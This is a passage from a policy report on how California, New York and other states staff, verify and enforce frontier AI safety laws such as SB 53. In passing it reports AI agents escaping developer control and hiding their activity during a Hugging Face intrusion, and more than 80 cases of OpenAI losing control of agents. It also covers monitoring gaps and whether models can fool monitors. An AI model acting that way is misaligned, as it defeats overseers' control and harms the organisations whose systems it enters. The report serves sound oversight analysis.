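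In every row, Cal OES has enough time for a basic check of all the documents but not for a technical review of them all. In most cases, it could do a technical review of the summaries alone. Even if other duties took three quarters of the two employees' time, they would have 900 hours left, slightly more than the 800 that the summaries need in the first row.

But the table only measures staff time. If neither employee understands model evaluations, they can't do any technical reviews, however many hours they have. On the first row's assumptions, reviewing everything would take about three specialists with no other duties. That is a small team for a state government, so finding qualified people and getting developers to answer their questions are bigger obstacles than the number of staff needed.

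### Whether the state has to check

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues against relying on disclosure. It calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency but objects that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions, which will probably catch only egregious cases.

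ARI also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could say in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't think the risk is important. A company that regretted making a stronger commitment could publish a weaker version. Zhu's results suggest this second worry is realistic, since most of the changes he traced weakened commitments, although some may have been reasonable corrections.

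Defenders of the law start from the difficulty of writing good rules for AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may lock in bad policy, and one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure offers a way out because it produces evidence for later rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise calls SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". On this view, the state doesn't have to check everything itself, because researchers, journalists and investors can read what companies publish, and employees can report what their companies leave out.

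Outside review of published documents has worked fairly well. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks in more detail than Cal OES is likely to manage, and the nonprofit The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Outsiders also noticed that Grok 4 was released without a model card.

For the most part, outside readers can judge only what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, they can't tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes well. Public attention has not stopped companies from weakening their commitments.

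The law may even encourage vagueness, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, and vague thresholds give the attorney general very little to enforce. Cal OES or the attorney general could reduce this problem by publishing an example of an adequately specific framework. Developers would not have to follow it, but those whose frameworks were much less specific would be expected to explain why. Ziosi and colleagues rightly include the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the law works.

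The two sides agree more than they seem to, since Ziosi and colleagues also want government bodies to verify companies' claims and say that California has to get better at assessing AI systems. Both sides cite the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues that inspired SB 53. The Legislature has not restored the audit requirement it cut from SB 53. The auditor laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 don't require developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

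Newsom has since moved towards the critics. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. If the Legislature agrees, reviewers will have an official standard to apply. Until then, relying on outside readers is reasonable for the documents that outsiders can read.

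### The summaries that only Cal OES can read

That policy doesn't work for internal-use risk summaries, which the California Legislature exempted from public records requests. An employee might report a misleading summary, but only if they had seen it and knew enough about the company's internal AI use to notice the problem. Contractors are in a weaker position because, according to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments removed them from the bill's whistleblower protections.

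These documents cover the growing role of AI in AI research and development. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Companies publish such figures voluntarily and in different ways, so policymakers can't compare companies. Risk summaries could make that comparison possible if all developers reported the same things in them.

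A developer could truthfully write in its summary that it monitors its internal agents for dangerous behaviour and that staff review the cases its monitors flag, even if staff read very few of those cases. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. A generalist would probably find the developer's statement reassuring, but a specialist would know to ask how many flagged cases a person reads, how the company chooses them, and whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors.

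Charnock and colleagues offer a ready-made list of questions about what a company's internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it applies, and who makes the decisions. The questions include how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. They recommend giving the sensitive details to regulators in private, which the summaries allow.

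Cal OES could turn that list into a two-page template and ask every large developer to use it. It cannot require them to, but they might agree because a template would spare them from guessing what the state wants. In New York, the DFS office could require a template by rule, ideally before the first summaries arrive in April 2027. If both states used the same template, developers would have little reason to refuse California's.

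A template would also make the review much easier. If each developer answered the same questions every quarter, a generalist could put the answers in a spreadsheet and see that one company had doubled the time its agents work unsupervised, or had stopped answering a question. A specialist could then spend their limited time on those changes. CalMatters reported that Newsom's expert group wants to go further and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That would give Cal OES at least one figure to compare across companies.

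Five developers on the default schedule would have sent Cal OES about fifteen summaries by the start of October 2026. Cal OES doesn't appear to have published how many it has received, or whether anyone who understands model evaluations has read them. Legislators should ask about both, and about how many follow-up questions Cal OES has sent to developers. The law specifies so little about what the summaries must contain that a careful reader would almost always have questions. If Cal OES has sent none, that would suggest it is only filing the summaries away.

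## Finding technical expertise: staff, contractors and outside verifiers

Cal OES has someone who could understand the internal-use risk summaries. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, became the office's AI Science Advisor in June 2026. A nonprofit, not the state, employs him and places him at Cal OES.

A state that needs technical experts can hire them, borrow them from another organisation, or approve private verifiers to do the checking. California is trying all three, while Illinois will rely mostly on private auditors. New York has started by hiring a compliance lawyer.

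### Hiring through the civil service

Cal OES employs over 1,500 people. According to its careers page, applicants must first pass an examination for a particular job class. Each class has a pay range, and people new to state government generally start at the bottom.

Three Cal OES job advertisements show what the office pays experienced staff, though none of the jobs involves AI. They are for a *Program Manager I, Office of Emergency Services*, a *Senior Emergency Services Coordinator, Office of Emergency Services* and a research data specialist. The table converts the monthly pay to yearly figures and adds two kinds of post that the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), Chen's employer, fills in state agencies.

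| Post | Employer | Pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Emergency Services Coordinator | Cal OES | $84,312–$107,448 |
| Research Data Specialist II | Cal OES | $91,680–$114,732 |
| Program Manager I | Cal OES | $98,760–$122,904 |
| Science and technology policy fellow | CCST | $70,304 |
| AI Science Advisor | CCST | $190,000–$220,000 |

The lowest salary for an AI Science Advisor is $67,000 more than the highest for a Program Manager I. Leading AI companies pay still more, commonly advertising research jobs at over $300,000 a year plus shares. So few people will leave a frontier developer for even the advisor's salary. The job is more likely to attract people who work for nonprofits or universities, or who want to work in government enough to take a pay cut.

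California seems to have enough money for salaries at the advisor's level. It gives Cal OES $309,000 a year for each of its two SB 53 positions, to cover salary, benefits, equipment and overheads. A salary of $205,000 plus benefits, assumed to be 40 percent of salary, would come to $287,000. The harder problem is finding a job class that allows the salary. Some state classes pay more than the three in the table, but Cal OES doesn't appear to have published which classes it chose or whether it has filled the positions.

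Job changes among contributors to the Carnegie report are a small example of the competition for expertise. Ziosi and colleagues note that six contributors changed employers after doing their part of the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, went to OpenAI. Three others went to a philanthropic funder or a research institute, and only one, Chen, went to a state agency.

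### The two science advisors

The Legislature established CCST in 1988 to give policymakers scientific advice. CCST (2026) announced two AI appointments in July, Chen at Cal OES and Justin Norman at the Department of Technology. CCST formally employs both, but each works full-time in a state agency under a memorandum of understanding.

Chen previously worked at METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. He helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI agents, and contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which agents did things their operators hadn't intended. At Cal OES he reports to Matthew Sage, the commander of Cal-CSIC, and advises on critical safety incidents, cyber defence and the risks from developers' internal use of models. In the announcement, he said he looked forward to reviewing developers' assessments of those risks, so Cal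 OES seems to intend for someone to read the summaries, even though SB 53 doesn't require it.

CCST's *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026), the advertisement for Chen's post, listed a PhD or equivalent experience, at least ten years in technology or cybersecurity, and experience training and deploying frontier models as preferred qualifications. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has all of these. CCST's account of Chen's career is mostly about evaluation and policy, which is probably the more useful background for this job, because someone reading a risk summary needs to know how a test can be misleading but doesn't need to have trained a large model.

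Norman is an engineer with more than 20 years' experience, including senior AI jobs at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, and at companies such as Yelp. He is helping the Department of Technology advise the Legislature on SB 53's definitions. The department's only permanent position for this work is a coordinating job, so his technical experience should help.

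Borrowing Chen was quick. He started about two months after the Cal OES post appeared on a jobs site on 9 April, whereas the Department of Technology allowed up to five months to fill jobs on its new procurement team. But SB 53 had already been in force for five months when Chen started, so Cal OES could have received the first summaries before then.

The arrangement is also fragile. Chen's post required a commitment of at least one year. CCST's *AI Science Advisor* (2026), the advertisement for Norman's post, gives an end date of June 2027, six months before the department's second report on definitions is due. The post can be extended only if there is funding and a need for it. CCST's announcement doesn't say who pays for either post. According to CCST (2026), the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation supported the programme's first science advisor, who works on natural resources. If a foundation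 also pays for the AI advisors, California's best technical help depends on a donor's priorities.

Chen's past work also creates a possible conflict of interest. He advised leading developers on their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so he may now have to judge documents he helped shape. Nearly everyone with his experience would have the same problem, and it isn't a good reason to leave the post empty. Cal OES could ask him for a list of the companies he advised and have someone else check his conclusions about them.

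The more immediate problem is that Chen is only one person. On the assumptions in the previous section, technical review of the summaries alone would take about 800 hours a year, nearly half of a full-time job. He also has to help with incidents, plan the state's responses to AI emergencies and coordinate with other agencies. If incident reports arrived while he was on holiday, Cal OES would again have to rely on its cybersecurity staff.

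He may have some help. CCST's *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*, another job advertisement, describes the programme as also placing Senior AI Fellows at Cal OES and the Department of Technology, but it names nobody. CCST's older fellowship is a cheaper source of scientists. A careers page at Vanderbilt University's medical school lists a fellow's salary as $70,304 and notes that applicants don't need policy experience. The fellows are scientists and engineers from many fields, so one might know a lot about pathogens but nothing about language models. That fellow could still have the expertise Cal OES lacks for handling a report about a biological weapon.

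CCST's policy fellows are also outside the state civil service under California Government Code section 18599.5, if a memorandum with the agency covers their selection and placement. The section doesn't mention the newer science advisors. If the Legislature wants to keep using advisors, it could add them to the section to remove any doubt about whether they are exempt too.

### Universities, consultants and other states

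A professor may be willing to help the state while keeping a university post. CCST's advertisement for Chen's job offered an employee exchange that would let the person hired keep a closer tie to their home institution. The state would have to check that institution for ties to AI developers, which fund a good deal of academic research and supply some of the computing power for it.

California has shown it can get policy advice from academics quickly. When Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026, he gave the Government Operations Agency less than two months to complete it. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, whom the Governor of California lists as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They are well qualified to say what a law should require, but their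 published biographies are mainly about governance, and the state would need different people to judge whether a developer's hacking test was sound.

Consultants can do that kind of work at short notice if the contract is already in place. Cal OES's SB 53 budget doesn't mention any money for them. The consultants who know most about frontier models may also have conflicts of interest, because they often work for the companies that build them. For example, Anthropic formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in 2026 to set up an evaluation practice. If Cal OES hired Accenture to assess Anthropic's risk summary, Accenture would be checking its own business partner.

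States could also share specialists. At the $287,000 estimated above, three specialists would cost $861,000 a year. If California, New York and Illinois split that equally, each would have access to the whole team for the cost of one specialist. A shared team would suit the work because the same few developers will send similar documents to all three states. However, SB 53, unlike New York's act, doesn't provide for sharing the risk summaries. Until California changes that, the team might be able to discuss a company's New York summary but not its California one.

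Cal-CSIC will also gain staff who know about AI through a separate state programme. Newsom announced in August that the programme, based in Cal-CSIC, will use AI to find software flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). Every state agency must also have an AI cybersecurity officer. These people will defend the state's own systems, so they can't be counted as reviewers of developers' documents. Hiring them may make it harder to recruit reviewers, since dozens of agencies will now be looking for people who understand both AI and security.

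### Federal expertise and classified knowledge

One argument against state oversight is that the federal government has the necessary knowledge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates frontier models and can consult the defence and intelligence agencies. Much of what those agencies know about weapons is classified, so a Cal OES official without a security clearance can't lawfully see the information needed to check a developer's claim that its model gives no useful help with a nuclear weapon.

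The argument is close to decisive for nuclear weapons, and strong for biological weapons and hacking by foreign governments. It is much weaker for the risks that dominated 2026. OpenAI relied on private organisations to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and understanding why the agents hid their activity required experience with AI agents. Much document review doesn't require secret information either. For example, anyone can ask how many flagged cases a company's staff read each week.

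The argument therefore supports asking for federal help more than leaving the work to the federal government. A federal specialist could read a developer's claim about weapons and tell Cal OES whether it was sound, without revealing the classified reasons. Cal OES can already send incident reports to the federal government, but to be confident that it could also send a risk summary, it would need the developer's consent or a change in the law.

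California and CAISI do not appear to have announced an agreement of this kind. The state does have people who know whom to contact, since Chen has dealt with CAISI before and Reich advised its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. But President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, so CAISI might have to refuse California's requests even if its staff wanted to help. The state would be unwise to rely on CAISI in place of its own experts.

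Congress could create a federal system for licensing verifiers. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license private verifiers to audit frontier models twice a year, and would override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require twice-yearly assessments by verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. Both were still proposals in October, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

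### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

Newsom signed two California laws on private AI auditors and verifiers in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations, private bodies qualified to assess AI systems for safety. To be designated, a body must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", as Kalkar and colleagues quote the law. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

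Neither law requires a developer to use a verifier or an auditor. A company could hire a designated organization for one model and not for the next. In November, Newsom's administration published proposals that include making verification compulsory.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September, sets earlier deadlines for the agency's work. The agency must publish its application requirements, procedures and criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete a second set of duties by 1 December 2027. The order identifies those duties only by a section of the Government Code, but they are presumably the ones in AB 1405, because the governor's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) describes the order as speeding up both laws. Kalkar and colleagues give the laws' own dates as 2028 for designating verifiers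 and 2029 for registering auditors.

If all goes well, California will have criteria by the May deadline, and organizations will be able to apply to become verifiers. It won't have any designated verifiers by then, because the agency will still have to judge the applications.

The deadlines also fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His order stays in force unless the next governor withdraws it, but a governor with other priorities could let its deadlines slip. The order states that it creates no enforceable rights, so a developer or campaign group couldn't use it to sue over a missed deadline. The dates in the two laws would still apply if the order were withdrawn or its deadlines were missed.

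### Illinois's audits and Connecticut's pilot

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires every large frontier developer to have an independent audit each year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the act names no authority to decide whether an auditor qualifies. Presumably the developer will choose the auditor and the state will find out afterwards who it was, so the audit will already be finished if IEMA-OHS or the attorney general thinks the auditor was unqualified.

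The audits will check whether a company complied with its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass without doing much about catastrophic risk. State agencies will receive redacted copies of the reports, so they may see an auditor's conclusion without all the evidence for it.

California's designations could help developers that need an Illinois audit in 2028, since they would have an obvious reason to pick an organization that California had already vetted. That demand would give verifiers a reason to apply to California even though nobody there has to hire them. For this to work, California's Government Operations Agency would have to judge its first applicants in the eight months between May 2027 and January 2028.

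Connecticut is running a voluntary pilot under HB 5222, which passed in May 2026. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organizations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company can use its verification as supporting evidence if someone sues it. That gives companies a reason to take part, which SB 813 doesn't offer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

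### Whether verifiers save the state any expertise

If private verifiers examine the developers, state officials don't have to repeat every test, but they still have to write the criteria, judge the applicants, read the audits and notice when a verifier is too close to a client. The table estimates the hours this work would take for ten verifiers and five developers, with each developer audited once a year. The hours are assumptions, chosen to be roughly consistent with those in the previous section.

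| Task | Hours in the first year | Hours in a later year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria and procedures, then updating them | 600 | 120 |
| Judging applications at 60 hours each (ten, then three a year) | 600 | 180 |
| Checking ten verifiers for conflicts of interest at 16 hours each | 160 | 160 |
| Reading five audits at 40 hours each | – | 200 |
| Re-examining two audits in depth at 120 hours each | – | 240 |
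| Total | 1,360 | 900 |

Each year after the first, the work takes about half of one full-time employee's time. If the state did its own technical review of all the developers' documents, that would take about 5,040 hours, so outside verifiers could cut the state's work by more than four fifths.

A state that relies on outside verifiers needs almost as much technical skill as one that reviews developers itself. To judge a verifier's application, an official has to look at how the verifier tests for hacking ability and decide whether a dangerous model could pass. A reviewer at Cal OES would have to make the same judgment about a developer's own tests. Reading an audit can be harder than reading the original assessment, because the official has to work out what the auditor didn't examine. Conflict-of-interest checks are the main exception, since a good compliance lawyer can do most of them.

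A state with no specialists could still approve verifiers by copying its criteria from an international standard and checking that applicants had filled in the forms, but it would not know which ones were competent. The resulting list might be worse than no list, because developers could point to the state's approval when someone questioned their safety claims.

Private verifiers are still worth having. A state needs one or two specialists to supervise them, compared with about three to do all the reviews itself, and verifiers can pay salaries that a state can't. They can also place staff inside a company, with access that Cal OES has no power to demand. Those staff could see the tests directly, while a state official usually sees only the company's description of them.

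### Who pays the verifier and who chooses it

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that developers keep paying for verification but stop choosing who does it. A frontier developer usually picks and pays its outside evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The researchers compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages got higher ratings than they deserved.

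One proposal is for developers to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose a verifier for each job and pay it from the fund, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient verifier and verifiers wouldn't lose business by being strict. The US already does something partly similar for audits of public companies, which must pay fees to support the board that inspects their auditors. California would need new legislation to create the fund. New York could start more easily because its act already makes developers pay for the DFS office.

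Separating the money leaves other ties in place. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' own staff and contractors. Kalkar and colleagues point to research suggesting that evaluators and developers' employees often know each other socially and share a view of which AI risks matter. An evaluator can be honest and still fail to look for a danger that nobody in their circle worries about. Their suggested safeguards include:

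- barring individuals from evaluating a company in which they or a close relative own shares
- forbidding verifiers to sell advice to the companies they evaluate
- limiting each designation to particular kinds of work, so that an expert on classroom software can't assess a model's hacking ability
- testing evaluators with simulated cases mixed in with their real ones
- having the state re-examine a sample of finished evaluations, some of them picked at random
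- letting a verifier report that it didn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion

Letting verifiers give a verdict other than pass or fail would matter a lot in practice, because otherwise a company that withheld data might get the benefit of the doubt. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, and disputes about what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

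Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they have a stake in their call for more evaluation. They want verifiers to cover everyday harms in workplaces and public services as well as catastrophic risk. Those harms are more common, and other laws may need verifiers for them. But a state with one or two specialists would do better to start with frontier developers, since there are few of them and the damage could be much greater.

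### How the Government Operations Agency is placed

The Government Operations Agency doesn't appear to have announced any staff for designating verifiers. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 more than two months after the June budget. Unless the Legislature acts early, new money will have to wait for the budget that starts in July 2027, two months after the criteria are due. The agency will probably have to write the criteria with its current staff.

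The agency's nearest specialist is Norman, at its Department of Technology. It can also ask Chen at Cal OES, which it consulted on the November recommendations. Both men already have enough work to fill their time. Norman's department must send the Legislature its first report on definitions by 1 January, so he should have more time in the four months before the May deadline. The outside experts could help again, as long as none of them later applies to become a verifier or works for an applicant.

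Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a designating body might do better outside government, where salary caps and changes of administration would affect it less. They cite ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees. California has chosen an agency with both problems. It could get around the salary cap by asking CCST for another advisor. Chen's recruitment took two months, so an advisor advertised for in January might be able to start by March.

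The agency could also make the job smaller by at first designating verifiers only to check compliance with a published framework and to test models for hacking ability. People know how to do both reasonably well. No one yet has a reliable way to verify that a model has no hidden goals, so a designation for that work would overstate what any applicant could do.

Outsiders will be able to judge some of this from May 2027. If the criteria require qualifications and written procedures but no example of the applicant's testing, that would suggest that no specialist helped write them. Once the first designations appear, the number of applicants the agency rejected will also be informative, since some should fail in a field this new.

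## Investigating and penalising violations

A verifier, an employee or a journalist may discover that a frontier developer has broken SB 53, but only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, about two months after he announced an investigation. He based the suit on older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He is seeking penalties under the unfair competition law, and SB 53's own penalties remain untested.

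### How the attorney general learns of a violation

Cal OES can send the attorney general an incident report that arrived late or left out something important, but it has nothing to send if the developer never filed one. It also may not be allowed to share developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general could demand a summary from the developer, but he would first need a reason to suspect a problem with it.

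Some violations, such as a missing transparency report, are visible from outside the company, but usually only an insider would know that a test described in a report never took place.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell them every month what the company has done about their concerns.

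The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of state law. It would protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53, but probably not someone who reported a danger that broke no law. New York's general whistleblower law is broader in that it also protects independent contractors.

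SB 53 offers no reward for information, although employees who provide it may risk their careers and valuable shares. California's Department of Justice doesn't appear to have published how many employees have reported to it, and its first summary of those reports is due in 2027.

The public can also report violations. In a press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice asks anyone who knows about the Hugging Face intrusion or similar incidents to contact the department online. But the cases made public so far began with a watchdog group and the companies' own announcements.

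### Getting the evidence

California's SB 53 doesn't give the state's attorney general any special investigative powers, but as the head of a state department, he can already subpoena documents or testimony before filing a case. New York's attorney general can use subpoenas to investigate repeated or persistent illegality by a business.

A company that objects to a California subpoena can make the state go to court to enforce it. That takes time, and the company can dispute the scope of each request. Once the state sues, it can use discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A judge can then penalise a party that withholds evidence.

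Bonta announced his investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI looked forward to providing information. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI then sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

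The inquiry still produced an important disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that nobody is known to have submitted through the Cal OES portal. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The power to question a company directly is more useful than the incident form for finding out how often agents escape.

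Lawyers also need help understanding what they receive. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that in February, Bonta described an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" and said his office was "beefing up" its expertise. This resembles the programme in SB 69, which the Legislature declined to pass in 2025. Bonta evidently didn't need a new law to start building one, but without SB 69's 28 positions he has to find the staff elsewhere.

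Those staff will have plenty of other AI work. In January, Bonta opened an investigation into nonconsensual sexually explicit images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. His office is also preparing to enforce new laws on companion chatbots for children and on toys that contain chatbots. Lawyers who understand AI will be useful for all of this work, so they may have little time left for SB 53.

### What the state has to prove

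SB 53's penalties are civil, so the state must show that a violation is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal case. The table sets out what the state would need to prove for each kind of violation by a large frontier developer.

| Violation | What the state must show | Where a case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | The law required the document, and the developer didn't publish or send it on time | The developer disputes that its model passed 10^26 operations |
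| Unreported incident | The event fits the definition of a critical safety incident, and the developer didn't report it within 15 days of discovery | The event falls outside the definition, or the date of discovery is unclear |
| False statement | A statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework, was materially false or misleading | The developer made the statement in good faith, and it was reasonable at the time |
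| Breach of framework | The framework required something on a particular date, and the developer didn't do it | The wording is too vague to show what the developer had promised |

Failure to publish a transparency report is the easiest violation to prove, and a paralegal could assemble much of the case file. The state needs the model's release date and evidence that the law covers the model, but it doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger.

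False statements vary in how hard they are to prove. If a developer wrote that outside testers had spent two weeks trying to get past a model's safeguards, but its emails showed that they had been given two days, the state would have a strong case, because the claim is specific and the company knew the truth. The case would be weak if the developer had written only that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The state would need expert witnesses to show that this was unreasonable, and the company would have experts of its own.

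A case over a company's safety framework also depends on what the company wrote in it, so a vague commitment gives the state little to enforce. To show that a company broke a clear commitment, the state's lawyers would need its internal records, and often a specialist to explain whether what the company did matched the test it had described.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known accusation under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had placed in the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity.

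*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

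The two sides therefore disagreed about both the wording and the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that, either way, OpenAI should have settled the question before the release.

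OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also indirect. The company relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The state would have a better chance of winning on the framework's wording than on the model's autonomy. A judge can read a framework without knowing how to test an AI system, and a company shouldn't be able to reinterpret a promise once it becomes inconvenient. But if the text allows both readings, a judge might hesitate to penalise OpenAI for choosing one of them. The most useful evidence would be internal messages from before the release. If they showed that OpenAI's staff had assumed the safeguards applied, the company's later explanation would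 be much harder to believe.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It isn't clear whether the Midas Project also filed a formal complaint with the state, and no official finding appears to have followed. The attorney general's office is normally silent during an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether its lawyers examined and rejected a complaint or never had time to read it.

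The dispute also shows that outsiders can do the early work of an investigation. The Midas Project compared a public framework with a public safety report and identified a specific clause. A state lawyer could have started from there, and the state would mainly have contributed by getting the internal records.

### The suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

Bonta's suit against OpenAI makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safeguards and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The complaint also covers other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites.

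OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had investigated openly and would keep working with Bonta's office. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

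The intrusion fell outside SB 53's reporting duty and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But a developer has to follow its framework whether or not a reportable incident occurs, and the framework has to cover risks from internal use. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If any of those policies were in OpenAI's framework, the company may have violated SB 53 even though it didn't have to report the intrusion.

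The older laws have several advantages for the state. Under them, Bonta doesn't have to connect OpenAI's statements or conduct to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. He can also ask for court orders, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. The suit would make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

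There is also a budgetary reason to use the Unfair Competition Law. Penalties under that law go into the state's consumer-protection fund, where they could help pay for later cases. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review doesn't list SB 53 penalties among those that go into the fund.

SB 53 may still be useful in cases like this. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can use a breach of another law to prove its case. SB 53 also requires developers to publish frameworks, and a published promise is good evidence if the state wants to show that a company misled people.

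Campaign groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, although they can't collect civil penalties. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order rather than money, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which could be difficult for organisations whose main complaint is about public danger. If the nonprofits succeed, companies will face enforcement that doesn't depend on the number of lawyers the state employs.

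### What a penalty would cost a developer

Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. New York's limit rises to $3 million after the first violation. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, and has almost certainly grown since. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

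| Violations by one developer | Maximum in California | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year | Maximum in New York | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 26 minutes | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| 5 | $5 million | 2.2 hours | $13 million | 5.7 hours |
| 20 | $20 million | 8.8 hours | $58 million | 25.4 hours |

The number of violations therefore matters a lot, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If a company releases a model without running three of the tests it promised, the state could call that one violation or three. It might also try to count each day the model stayed available as a separate violation. A developer will argue for the lowest number, and the first case to reach judgment will influence later ones.

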